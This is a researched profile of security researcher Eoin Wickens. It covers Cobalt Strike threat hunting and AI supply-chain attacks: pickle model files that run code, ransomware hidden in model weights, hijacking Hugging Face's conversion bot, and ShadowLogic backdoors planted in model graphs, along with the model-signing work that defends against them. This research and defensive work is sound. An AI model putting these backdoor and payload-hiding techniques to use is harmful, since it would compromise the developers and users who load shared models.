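# Eoin Wickens: from malware research to AI security

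## Who is Eoin Wickens, and how did he come to work on AI security?

Eoin Wickens is an Irish security researcher who studies attacks on artificial intelligence systems. He is Director of Threat Intelligence at HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells software for protecting AI models. Before working on AI security, he analysed ordinary malware at BlackBerry. Developers download trained AI models from strangers much as they download programs, and he and his colleagues have shown how these models can carry attacks. He is also involved in an effort to let the makers of models sign them.

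Malware analysis means taking malicious software apart to learn what it does, how to detect it and who may be behind it. Threat intelligence means collecting and interpreting evidence about attackers, their tools and their targets so that defenders can act on it, for example by blocking a gang's servers before the gang uses them. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. In a simple case, an attacker alters a malicious program until a detection model classifies it as harmless.

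Developers store and share a trained model in a model file, which holds the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and sometimes its structure or code. The AI supply chain is the datasets, models, tools and hosting sites that a finished AI system depends on. A firm that builds a chatbot on a model from a public site relies on the site and on whoever uploaded the model, usually without knowing much about either.

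### Degree, posts and dates

Wickens has an honours degree in computer science from Cork Institute of Technology, according to The Enterprisers Project's *Eoin Wickens*, an undated author biography. The biography, which gives no year for the degree, also lists him as a regional member lead of Cyber Ireland, an Irish cybersecurity association.

His next documented job was at BlackBerry, a Canadian former phone maker that had moved into security software. BlackBerry listed him as a threat researcher and a speaker in a webinar about a book it had just released. The webinar page has no date, but BlackBerry had scheduled the book for November 2021, so he was very probably there by the end of that year. Later biographies are less specific. BSides Las Vegas' *Eoin Wickens* (2024), a conference profile, mentions earlier work in threat research, threat intelligence and malware reverse engineering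 without naming an employer.

He moved to HiddenLayer between March and early October 2022, but the evidence does not give a more exact date. The company did not exist before March, and the first article listed under his name there is dated 4 October. When HiddenLayer (2022) announced its research team on 23 August, it quoted Tom Bonner, a former BlackBerry colleague of Wickens, but did not mention Wickens. A HiddenLayer team page has a September date beside Wickens's name, but this is more likely the date someone posted his profile than the date he joined, because the page also has 1 September 2022 beside Bonner, who was already speaking for the company in August.

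The Enterprisers Project calls Wickens a senior researcher at HiddenLayer, probably his earliest title there. By August 2024, when he taught a four-hour workshop with Travis Smith at BSides Las Vegas, he was Technical Research Director. *Models Always Lie*, a podcast episode from the Norwegian security firm mnemonic, gives him the same title, and BSidesSF (2025) lists him as "Technical Research Director - Field". He then became Director of Threat Intelligence, the title in Informa Connect's *Eoin Wickens* (2025), a speaker page for a regulation forum in Brussels that September. The change may have come some months earlier, since conference biographies often lag behind promotions. He still held the post in November 2026, according to the staff list in HiddenLayer's *Advancing the Science of AI Security*.

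### Hunting Cobalt Strike at BlackBerry

His main documented work from his years at BlackBerry is a book about Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks. Companies hire "red teams" to break into their networks, and Cobalt Strike gives these teams the tools they need once they are inside. Criminals use cracked or leaked copies to get the same capabilities.

The tool's Beacon program runs on the victim's machine. It can log keystrokes, take screenshots, steal passwords and files, and gain higher privileges, as BlackBerry explained in a blog post on the book. The tool's Team Server software runs on the attacker's side, where it sends commands to the Beacons and receives what they collect.

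Cobalt Strike's popularity made attackers harder to identify. If a gang writes its own malware, the malware is a clue to the gang, but many groups used Cobalt Strike. BlackBerry's examples included APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, and the operators of the Dridex malware. Finding a Beacon on a network was therefore little help in working out who had put it there, so the book's approach was to look at how each user had configured the tool.

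BlackBerry (2021) announced *Finding Beacons in The Dark: A Guide to Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a 133-page e-book, on 13 October 2021. In its publicity, BlackBerry credits its Research & Intelligence Team as a whole. Wickens's own biographies, including SANS's *Eoin Wickens*, call him a co-author, and he appeared in the webinar with Jim Simpson, then BlackBerry's Director of Threat Intelligence, and Bonner, then a Distinguished Threat Researcher. This is good evidence that he co-wrote the book, but it doesn't show which parts he wrote or justify crediting him alone with the system the book describes.

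In BlackBerry's *All Your Beacon Are Belong to Us*, Steve Miller, a researcher at the security company Stairwell, recalls that system beginning as a project to detect Cobalt Strike and growing into an automated platform for collecting data from Team Servers in bulk. The work has four stages, and publications from other companies that ran similar hunts add technical detail.

The *2021 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2022), from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, lists the steps an attacker takes to prepare a server: acquire a machine, install the software, register an encryption certificate, and open a port to the internet. Each step leaves traces that a scanner can detect before the attacker sends the first phishing email. A Team Server left on its default settings, for example, may show the certificate that comes with the software, or telltale headers in its replies to web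 requests. Using such methods, Recorded Future found servers an average of 35 days before other sources reported them, across all malware families.

Microsoft's *Hunting for Cobalt Strike* (2022) describes a hunt that starts from the records of a service that already scans the internet, so the researcher does not have to. One filter is JARM, a fingerprint computed from a server's responses to a series of attempts to open an encrypted connection. A JARM match is only a lead because it does not reliably distinguish Team Servers from other servers, so the hunt continues to another stage.

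A Team Server delivers Beacons to newly infected machines. A researcher who makes the right request can often get one too, which confirms that the machine is a Team Server. Strategic Cyber, the maker of Cobalt Strike, did this in February 2019. Its *Cobalt Strike Team Server Population Study* describes how the company connected to live servers over twelve days, downloaded their Beacons and analysed them.

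**Extracting the settings.** Every Beacon carries a block of configuration data, which the hunters want to extract. BlackBerry's *2022 Threat Report* (2022), which draws on the same line of work, lists much of what the block contains, including the ports the Beacon uses and the Windows process it will inject itself into (most often rundll32.exe, the default). The block also holds what Cobalt Strike calls a Malleable C2 profile, a set of instructions that governs how the Beacon behaves and what its network traffic looks like. Popular profiles in 2021 included amazon.profile and gmail.profile. Some Beacons also use domain fronting, which sends their traffic through a trusted content-delivery network so that it appears to be going to a legitimate site.

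Most of the grouping of servers relies on two settings. The first is a public encryption key. Cobalt Strike generates a key pair when somebody installs a Team Server, and it places the public key in every Beacon made on that server. BlackBerry considered these keys virtually certain to be unique to an installation. So if Beacons from two seemingly unrelated servers contain the same key, the servers can be grouped together, because the operator has probably copied one virtual machine to several places or used one Team Server to prepare payloads for others.

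The second is a hash of the Java archive that contains the Team Server's software. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. The team could match this hash against copies in public malware collections to tell which version an attacker was running and whether it was a licensed, trial or cracked copy. A hash with no match is still useful, because a private build that turns up on five servers suggests one owner.

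In BlackBerry's data, most of the ten most common keys belonged to leaked builds of Team Server. This weakens the grouping, because a shared key may mean only that people downloaded the same pirated copy. In those cases, an analyst would want another similarity, such as an unusual profile.

Wickens's BlackBerry colleagues Dean Given and T. J. O'Leary connected several seemingly separate campaigns to the Chinese group APT41, which had been using a Malleable C2 profile it created itself. They reported this in *Prolific hacking group APT41 exploited COVID-19 fears, reveals BlackBerry* (2021). Wickens is not named in the byline, and there is no reason to count the discovery among his results.

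The 2022 Threat Report describes an internal dataset of over 7,000 Team Servers and 60,000 Beacons. Recorded Future gives a lower figure for BlackBerry, roughly 6,000 servers in 2021, which it appears to have taken from the book, published before the year had ended. Recorded Future, a competitor of BlackBerry, counted 3,691 servers that year. It attributed the difference to BlackBerry's use of payload analysis as well as scanning, and took the gap as a sign of how many servers scanning alone misses.

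That is a compliment to the method, but it does not fully support BlackBerry's advertising, which called the book "the most comprehensive collection of cyber threat intelligence" on Team Servers ever produced. A few months later, Hu (2022), in *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*, released a dataset of more than 128,000 Beacons from over 24,000 servers. Yun Zheng Hu's team at the security firm NCC Group had been gathering it since 2018, so a comparison with BlackBerry's figures is not like for like, but it was a much bigger collection, and anybody could download it. The basic technique was not new in 2021 either, as the 2019 study by Cobalt Strike's maker shows. The book's contribution was more in automating the process and explaining to other defenders how to draw conclusions about attackers from large numbers of configuration files.

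Red teams also run Team Servers, so none of these counts, including the figure of seven thousand, is a count of criminal operations. Recorded Future admitted that it could not easily estimate what share of the servers it found belonged to legitimate testers.

The 2022 Threat Report is the other piece of BlackBerry work that names Wickens. Its acknowledgements list him among 46 people, including Bonner, Simpson, Given and Marta Janus, another researcher who later joined HiddenLayer. The report has a chapter on Cobalt Strike, which is close to his documented work, and a separate one on AI and adversarial attacks. The acknowledgements do not match names to chapters, so they don't show whether he worked on the AI chapter or whether his interest in AI security began there.

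### Cylance and the founding of HiddenLayer

HiddenLayer's history begins at another antivirus company, Cylance, which BlackBerry bought in February 2019. Older antivirus programs compared files with a list of known threats. Cylance had instead trained a machine-learning model to judge from a file's features whether it was malicious, so it could catch malware nobody had seen before. But an attacker could also study the model and look for its blind spots.

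HiddenLayer traces its origin to an attack of this kind on Cylance in 2019, which Chris Sestito, James Ballard and Tanner Burns encountered while working there. The best-known bypass of that year fits the description. In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that Cylance's model had a strong bias in favour of a particular video game. When they appended strings of text from the game's program file to malicious files, the model rated most of the samples as safe, even though the malware's behaviour had not changed.

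Sestito, Ballard and Burns concluded from the experience that companies were creating weaknesses in their machine-learning models for which nobody sold a defence, according to HiddenLayer's *Startup emerges from stealth mode after raising $6 million in seed funding*. After Cylance, Ballard worked in data science at two other security companies, Agari and Qualys, according to his HiddenLayer biography, before the three founded HiddenLayer in March 2022. The investment firm Ten Eleven Ventures led its first funding round.

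None of these accounts includes Wickens in the 2019 episode. They name the three founders, as does the short company history in AI Engineer's *AI Security*.

There is evidence that Wickens worked for BlackBerry, but none that he worked for Cylance. People sometimes run the two companies together, and HiddenLayer itself writes "Cylance/BlackBerry" in its biography of Ballard. The double label is accurate for Bonner, whom The Org's *Tom Bonner* lists as Director of Threat Research at Cylance and Distinguished Threat Researcher at BlackBerry. BlackBerry kept Cylance's technology after the purchase, and its name for some products, so Wickens may well have worked with that technology and those products, and alongside people who had come from Cylance. It is safe to say that he and Bonner were colleagues at BlackBerry, but "at BlackBerry/Cylance" would suggest that Wickens had a Cylance job too.

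The connection still matters to how he got into AI security because HiddenLayer recruited heavily from this circle. Bonner was its Senior Director of Adversarial Machine Learning Research by August 2022 and later led its research. Janus became a Principal Security Researcher. Simpson, who had been a director at BlackBerry, is now HiddenLayer's Principal Intel Analyst. In November 2026, the research team's page still listed Simpson, Janus and Wickens, but not Bonner. Like the founders, Andrew Davis, the Chief Data Scientist, and Malcolm Harkins, the Chief Security and Trust Officer, came from Cylance. Davis had trained models to detect malware.

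At least four people whom BlackBerry thanked in its 2022 Threat Report, including Wickens, were soon working at HiddenLayer. He most likely changed fields because he moved with a group of colleagues who already knew the founders or their former company. This is an inference from the names and dates, and he may have had other reasons that he has not published.

HiddenLayer's reasons for wanting malware researchers are better documented. In an August 2022 press release, the company said that most earlier work on adversarial machine learning had been mathematical and focused on making algorithms cope with malicious input. Its new team would study how organisations develop, package and deploy models, and search the surrounding software for weaknesses. Someone who had spent years analysing suspicious files was at least as useful for this work as a mathematician. Trained models are also distributed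 as files, and some common formats can run code when a user opens them.

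## What did he and his colleagues show about attacks through AI model files?

Training a large model takes a lot of money and computing time, so developers often start from one that somebody else has trained. Hugging Face, one of the biggest sites for sharing models, hosted more than 500,000 of them by February 2024. Some model files can run code, but people tend to open them without worry because they assume a model is just numbers. To someone with Wickens's background in malware, a model file that can run code looks much like an email attachment with a program hidden in it.

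He and Bonner discussed the problem in a 2023 CyberWire podcast interview, *Can ransomware turn machines against us?* Wickens compared it to an ordinary supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something the victim already trusts. Machines that load models are attractive targets because they often hold sensitive training data and have expensive processors that an attacker could use to mine cryptocurrency. Bonner added that data scientists were used to downloading models without a security check, and that most security software did not inspect the models' contents.

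### How a pickle file runs code

PyTorch, a popular library for building models, saves them with pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python, which carries them out one at a time and keeps its working data on a stack. In *Malice in Chains*, a set of conference slides from 2024, Janus, Bonner and Wickens count about 70 instructions, most of them routine. To rebuild a dictionary with one entry, for example, the interpreter creates an empty dictionary, puts the key and the value on the stack, and adds them to the dictionary.

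Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so pickle has instructions that fetch a function by name and another that calls it. By default, nothing limits which function that is. A file that prints a word on loading needs only four steps:

1. Fetch Python's print function and put it on the stack.
2. Put the word "hello" on the stack.
3. Wrap the word up as the function's input.
4. Call the function with that input.

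The interpreter then rebuilds the model as usual, so the user sees "hello" and gets a working model. If the file specifies a function that starts other programs, the interpreter calls that function instead.

None of this was new in 2022. Bonner said in the interview that Python's documentation had carried a red warning about pickle for about ten years, and *Never a dill moment* (2021), from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, had explained the danger for machine-learning models. Trail of Bits also released Fickling, a free tool that takes pickle files apart and looks for suspicious calls. Malicious calls are hard to tell from legitimate ones because PyTorch itself uses function calls to rebuild a model's weights. When the HiddenLayer team ran Fickling on an untouched model, it gave several warnings.

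### Ransomware in an image classifier

In *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, published on 6 December 2022, Wickens, Janus and Bonner altered ResNet18, a small model that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, so that loading it launched ransomware on their test machine. Researchers usually demonstrate this kind of attack by opening the Windows calculator. The team instead chose Quantum, a ransomware program that criminals were using at the time, because they hoped security managers would take more notice.

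An antivirus program might recognise ransomware that sat openly in the file, so the team hid it in the weights. A weight is usually a 32-bit number. The first bits set its sign and rough size, and the last ones make only tiny differences. Overwriting the last eight bits of the weight -0.0078125 shifts it by at most 0.00000024, and overwriting only the last three changes a typical weight by less than one part in a million. An attacker can therefore cut a program into three-bit pieces and write one into each weight.

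A model with 25 million weights has room for 75 million hidden bits, or about 9.4 megabytes, at three bits per weight. ResNet18 is smaller, but its largest layer has 2,359,296 weights, enough for about 885 kilobytes at three bits each or 2.4 megabytes at eight.

The hidden bytes do nothing until a pickle instruction starts a small program that collects the pieces and runs the result. Defenders have the best chance of catching the attack at that step. The team's statistical tests for the hidden data worked poorly. They sometimes found plain scripts, but encrypted data is hard to detect because it looks random, as do the last bits of ordinary weights.

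Fickling caught the more obvious ways of starting the program. The team then found a less familiar way that Fickling missed, and reported the gap before publishing. The article also includes a detection rule written in YARA, a pattern-matching language that malware analysts use. The rule lists Wickens as its author, with a HiddenLayer email address and the date 16 September 2022. This is the clearest evidence of his part in the project, and it suggests he had joined the company at least two weeks before his first article there appeared.

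The experiment was modest, with one model on one test machine. The article gives no accuracy figures for ResNet18 before and after the change, and cites an earlier paper, *EvilModel*, to show that hidden data does little harm to a model's performance. Bonner told The CyberWire that other people had already released tools for both halves of the attack. The team added a complete, working attack chain, using malware that its audience had reason to fear.

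Formats other than pickle are also risky. In 2022, Wickens and colleagues listed 16 formats and marked nine as able to run code when loaded. The nine included ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, but in their 2024 slides, they said nobody had yet got it to run code. TensorFlow's SavedModel format had looked safe in 2022. By 2024 the team had found that a model in that format could read and write files on the user's machine, which is enough to steal data or plant a program.

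### Hijacked models in circulation

After the December article, several people asked the team whether attackers were already doing this. HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022), published two weeks later, describes three malicious pickle files that had appeared in public repositories that year and that deployed Cobalt Strike and two similar tools, Metasploit and Mythic. The team thought the files probably didn't come from legitimate testers, because other malware had used the same servers, but it could not be sure anyone had used them in a real attack. One had the file name of a website icon, so the files are better evidence that attackers were using pickle than that they were using AI models.

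HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup*, published on 14 February 2023, describes models. The article has no byline, but HiddenLayer lists both it and *Pickle Files* under Wickens's name. Any co-authors he had on them are not on record.

The team had found three hijacked PyTorch models on VirusTotal, a site where people upload files to check them against many antivirus products. Someone in Taiwan had uploaded two of them within six minutes of each other in November 2022. Each had just two layers and contained a command that would give an outsider control of the machine. But the addresses they were set to contact were on the user's own machine or a private network, so the models were probably part of a security test. The command was in the middle of the pickle instructions, while off-the-shelf tools usually add it at the beginning or end, so the author may have modified PyTorch to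 make the models.

The third model, uploaded on 4 February 2023, was more elaborate. It contained a second model, which had a small program hidden in the weights of its seventh layer. The program only displayed a message that the user's computer was compromised. Its original file name was "benign.py", and somebody had compiled it about half an hour before the upload. HiddenLayer concluded that the author was probably testing whether antivirus products would detect the program.

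None of the products on VirusTotal flagged any of the three files. This is the report's strongest finding, and it holds regardless of who made the files. The report is much weaker as evidence of crime, because it identifies no victim and the most likely explanation for all three models is testing.

### The service that made models safer

Hugging Face developed Safetensors as an alternative to pickle. The format stores only numbers and descriptive data, so a file contains no code to run. To help users switch, Hugging Face offered a conversion service. When a user entered the name of a repository, the service made a Safetensors copy of the model, and a bot called SFconvertbot sent the copy to the repository's owner as a proposed change. Anyone could request a conversion for any public repository, including somebody else's.

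The service had to load the old model file to convert it, and it used PyTorch's ordinary loading function, so a malicious model could run code on the service meant to make it safe. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reported this flaw on 21 February 2024. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) names the report's authors as Wickens and Kasimir Schulz, a HiddenLayer colleague who also worked with him on ShadowLogic later that year.

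They first tested a copy of the converter on their own machine, using a model that printed "hi". They then showed that code in a model could run on the live service and contact a server outside Hugging Face. That code could also access the bot's token, which worked like a password. An attacker who stole the token could have proposed changes to any repository on the site as an official bot that owners trusted.

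Wickens and Schulz say they stopped once they had confirmed the problem and did not take the token. They also argued that an attacker could tamper with the running service so that it corrupted every model converted afterwards. The evidence for this is less direct, because they tested it only on an imitation of the service they had built.

The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. The team found that, among the ten most downloaded models from each company, those with an accepted change from the bot had over 16 million downloads in total in the previous month. These figures measure potential exposure, and HiddenLayer did not report finding any model that an attacker had altered this way. The title of its press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, is therefore stronger than the evidence.

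Hugging Face already ran the service in a container, which limited the danger to its own systems, and the conversion script included a warning for people who ran it on their own machines. HiddenLayer told the company about the problem before publishing, to give it time to close the service or add safeguards. The article does not mention a reply or a fix.

Hugging Face had also received an earlier warning from an outside review of the Safetensors library, which it had commissioned with the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) reported that the tool for converting PyTorch models could run arbitrary code. The basic weakness had been public for almost a year when Wickens and Schulz showed what it could lead to in a public service that ran the tool where a trusted bot's token was accessible.

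The same review led its sponsors to declare, in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, that the format was ready for general use. The 2024 study does not contradict them. The team compromised the converter and acknowledges in its own slides that the format itself runs no code, although *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, described the study as a way to compromise Safetensors.

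### ShadowLogic

The earlier attacks used a model to get a program onto somebody's computer. In *ShadowLogic*, published on 10 October, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) instead changed the model's answers through its computational graph, which describes the operations the model performs on its input and their order. Some formats, including ONNX, save this graph in the model file.

The team added a hidden rule to the graph. The rule replaces the model's answer when it detects a trigger chosen by the attacker. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Editing the graph requires no training, whereas researchers had usually planted such backdoors by training the model on doctored examples, which takes time and access to the training process.

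The team tried the attack on three models. In ResNet, the trigger was a red square in the corner of a photograph, and the altered model labelled all 11 marked photographs in the published results "tench", a kind of fish. The unaltered model labelled the same marked photographs correctly. YOLO, a system that finds objects in video, stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was also in view. Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, responded to a trigger word with a sentence the team had chosen. The team published demonstrations for YOLO and Phi-3 but no success rates.

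They also said that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning, the further training that companies often give a downloaded model to suit it to their own work. There is good reason to expect this, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights and normally leaves the graph unchanged. The hidden rule consists of fixed operations that training doesn't adjust, and it replaces the model's answer after the weights have been used to compute it. But the 2024 article reports no test of the claim, which SecurityWeek repeated.

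Ten months later, two of Wickens's colleagues tested this in *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025), using a small model that detects whether a picture contains a person. They gave one copy a ShadowLogic backdoor and another a conventional backdoor made by training on doctored pictures, then fine-tuned both on clean data.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Backdoor success on pictures with the trigger |
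|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.8% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic, after fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Conventional backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Conventional backdoor, after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Even with no backdoor, the model makes mistakes that count as successful attacks 36.2% of the time. Fine-tuning brought the conventional backdoor's success rate down to 35.7%, slightly below that, so it had in effect removed the backdoor, though Ring and Divyanshu wrote that it had more than halved the backdoor's effect. Fine-tuning did not affect the ShadowLogic backdoor, which also kept working after they converted the model to ONNX and then to a format for Nvidia's chips.

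That supports the 2024 claim, though the test covered only one small model and one short round of fine-tuning. The conventional backdoor was also clumsy, as it lowered the model's accuracy by nine points. The attack works only if the victim keeps the altered graph, because someone who copied just the weights into a clean version of the model would not copy the hidden rule.

The 2024 article overstated its case when it warned of "undetectable backdoors". The added branches are visible in its own diagrams, at least to someone who can compare them with the original graph, and by August 2025 HiddenLayer was advertising that its scanner could find them. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) applied the approach to the safeguards of large language models in *ShadowLogic*, a conference paper that Wickens did not co-author.

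### What the defences cover

Safetensors deals with the pickle problem most directly. An attacker could still hide bytes in the weights of a Safetensors file, but nothing in the file would run them. However, *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that sites such as Hugging Face are distributing more and more pickle files.

For people who still need those files, PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that blocks function calls outside an approved set. The security blog Hive Security recommends it over ordinary loading, but notes PyTorch's caution that it reduces the risk without removing it.

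Scanners check model files for dangerous instructions before anyone loads them, and attackers try to get past those checks. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle models on Hugging Face. CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source software, describes the case in *nullifAI*. The files were broken, but a broken pickle file can still run code because the interpreter may carry out the malicious instructions before it reaches the fault. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours, and the developers of the scanning tool Picklescan improved it to catch such files.

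Wickens has a professional interest in scanning. Patent Leaderboard lists him as a co-inventor, with Burns, Sestito, Ballard, Bonner and Janus, on a US patent for detecting threats in machine-learning models, granted in May 2025. HiddenLayer also sells a scanner, so its researchers are recommending a company product when they recommend scanning. In 2022 they also advised people to open downloaded models in an isolated environment, and asked model makers to choose safer formats and consider signing their work.

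Storing a model's weights in a safe format doesn't protect users from malicious code elsewhere in the repository. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. The malicious code was in a separate script, loader.py, which the instructions told users to run. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

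The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The company considered the numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer's report.

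HiddenLayer credits that discovery to its research team, so Wickens may have contributed, but there is no published record of it. In April 2025, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues published HiddenLayer's universal jailbreak, a way around the safety rules of many language models, in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*. Wickens is not named in the byline.

Code distributed with models was still causing security problems in September 2026. In a notice for CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, Kemerer (2026) warned users not to call one model-loading function on repositories they did not trust. There was no patch at the time. He advised developers to check whether the user had agreed to run a repository's code before downloading anything from it.

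## What is his part in the effort to sign AI models?

Someone who downloads a model usually can't tell who made it or whether anyone has altered it since, which is why a fake OpenAI release could fool people in May 2026. The name on a repository is weak evidence of who made the model. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Mihai Maruseac said that several accounts on Hugging Face offer copies of Llama, Meta's family of models, and that some belong to security researchers who want to demonstrate this weakness. He also mentioned interns who sabotaged each other's work by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, so that training resumed from the damaged copy.

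Wickens co-leads model-signing, an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) project that lets model makers digitally sign their models. OpenSSF is an industry body for the security of open-source software. The other co-leads are Martin Sablotny and Daniel Major of NVIDIA. Maruseac, who worked at Google when the project began and has since moved to OpenAI, chairs both the project and the OpenSSF working group that oversees it.

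### From proposal to specification

The idea of signing models predates the project. In 2022, Wickens, Janus and Bonner advised model makers to consider it. In October 2023, Google was encouraging the developers of machine-learning libraries to build signing into the functions that save and load models (Google, 2023).

In *Proposal for a SIG for model signing and transparency* (2024), dated 4 March, Maruseac asked the working group to set up a special interest group and named Wickens, Major and Google's Laurent Simon as its initial participants. The working group approved the proposal by 15 votes to none after a presentation by people from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Maruseac and White (2024) describe the presentation in *Spotlight on the OpenSSF AI/ML Working Group* but don't name the speakers. Wickens and Schulz had published their attack on Hugging Face's conversion service less than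 two weeks before the proposal, but a proposal backed by three companies had probably taken longer than that to prepare.

Version 1.0 of the software, a Python library and command-line tool, came out on 4 April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and two colleagues announced it in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) and published the OpenSSF Model Signing specification on 25 June. The specification defines the signature format so that other people can write compatible tools. Maruseac gave two reasons for it in the podcast. Some early adopters had started using a test format that version 1.0 dropped, which caused compatibility problems. Others wanted to write their tools in languages other than Python.

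Wickens was therefore involved from the start and is an author of both announcements. Neither describes what each of the four did, so it is unclear which parts of the design or the code are his. Maruseac has the more prominent role in the public record. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that works with OpenSSF on signing, published *Signing ML Artifacts* in 2025. The paper lists Maruseac as one of five editors and Wickens as one of eight contributors.

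### How signing works

Signing starts with hashes, which BlackBerry's team had used to recognise copies of Team Server. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and even a tiny change to the file gives a very different result. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

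A digital signature is a string computed from a message and a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, but can't use the public key to make new signatures.

The project combines the two as follows:

1. The maker's computer hashes every file in the model.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
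3. It signs the manifest.
4. The maker publishes the manifest and its signature together in one small file beside the model.
5. Before using the model, the user's computer checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.
6. It hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes two problems that the manifest solves. If the maker signed each file separately, an attacker could combine files from different releases, and every signature would still be valid. If the maker signed the whole model as one block, users would have to download and check all of it, even when they needed only one of several formats. With a manifest, they can check just the files they use. The signature is in a separate file, so the method works for any model format.

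Publishing the hashes without a signature would be simpler, but an attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hashes too. Users could keep the hash from their first download, but it would only show whether the file had changed since then. As Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*, it can't show that the first file was the right one.

### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

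A model maker who signs with an ordinary key pair has to keep the private key secret for as long as people rely on it, because a thief could use it to sign anything. Users also need a reliable way to get the public key.

A certificate helps with the second problem. It is a signed statement from an authority that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation, so users who trust the authority don't need to get each maker's key separately. But an attacker could still steal the private key. The project also accepts self-signed certificates, which have no outside authority behind them, so users have to decide for themselves whether the key is genuine.

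The project recommends Sigstore, a set of free services for signing open-source software. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, long enough to sign one model, and the signer's software then deletes the key. Sigstore records the event in a public log, so users can confirm years later that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, companies can also watch the log for signatures that someone else has made in their name.

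This removes the long-lived key, but an attacker who takes over the account can still sign. Until November 2026, a flaw in Sigstore also let an attacker with one stolen login token forge signatures indefinitely. The maintainers fixed it on the day they received the report, according to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*.

### A tampered model and a backdoored one

Suppose a model has three files, and its maker signs them and uploads them to a public site. An attacker then breaks into the site and adds a ShadowLogic backdoor to the file that holds the model's graph. A user who runs the check gets these results (the hashes are invented and shortened):

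| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the download | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7c1e | 7c1e | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | a94b | a94b | Yes |
| model.onnx | 3f08 | d562 | No |

A single mismatch makes the whole model fail verification. Red Hat signed a model from IBM's Granite family, deleted its config.json file and ran the check again. The tool reported "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch".

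The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the maker's signature would no longer match. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with another key, which would give a valid signature from the wrong signer. A user who tells the tool which signer to expect, as the Sigstore check requires, would catch this. Deleting the signature would work only on users who accept unsigned models.

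Suppose the backdoor was already in model.onnx when the maker signed it. A dishonest employee may have put it there, or it may have come with a model the maker downloaded and adapted. All three hashes match, the signature is genuine, and the tool correctly prints "Verification succeeded", because these are the files the maker signed.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key or account signed these exact files, but not that the files are safe, or even that the signer trained the model. For instance, NVIDIA's catalogue has a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 that NVIDIA signed. The people behind the fake OpenAI release could have signed their repository too, and only users who checked for OpenAI's identity would have noticed that the signature wasn't OpenAI's.

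Google acknowledged this limit when version 1.0 came out, saying that the guarantee depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. Ordinary software has had the same problem. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, reminded HiddenLayer's customers that backdoored software in the SolarWinds attack went unnoticed for months, partly because it had a valid signature. When attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024, the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process with valid signed records. A later batch, uploaded with a stolen token, had none. According to Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, the records didn't stop the attack, but they helped investigators tell the two batches apart.

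CoSAI goes too far when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If a signed model turns out to be harmful, the signature is evidence that the producer released it in that state.

The coalition is more convincing on when to sign. It recommends signing as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter the model between then and publication. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after optimising and packaging the model, so its signatures protect the model on the way to the customer but not during those earlier steps.

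### Scanning, datasets and provenance

For the backdoored model, the project's members recommend other measures alongside signing, including scanning. Pearcy argues that a scan shows what a model contained when it was examined, and a signature shows that the model in use is still the same one. This applies to any scanner, not only HiddenLayer's. By October 2025, VirusTotal, which had not detected the hijacked models of 2023, was working with Hugging Face and adding tools made for model files (VirusTotal, 2025).

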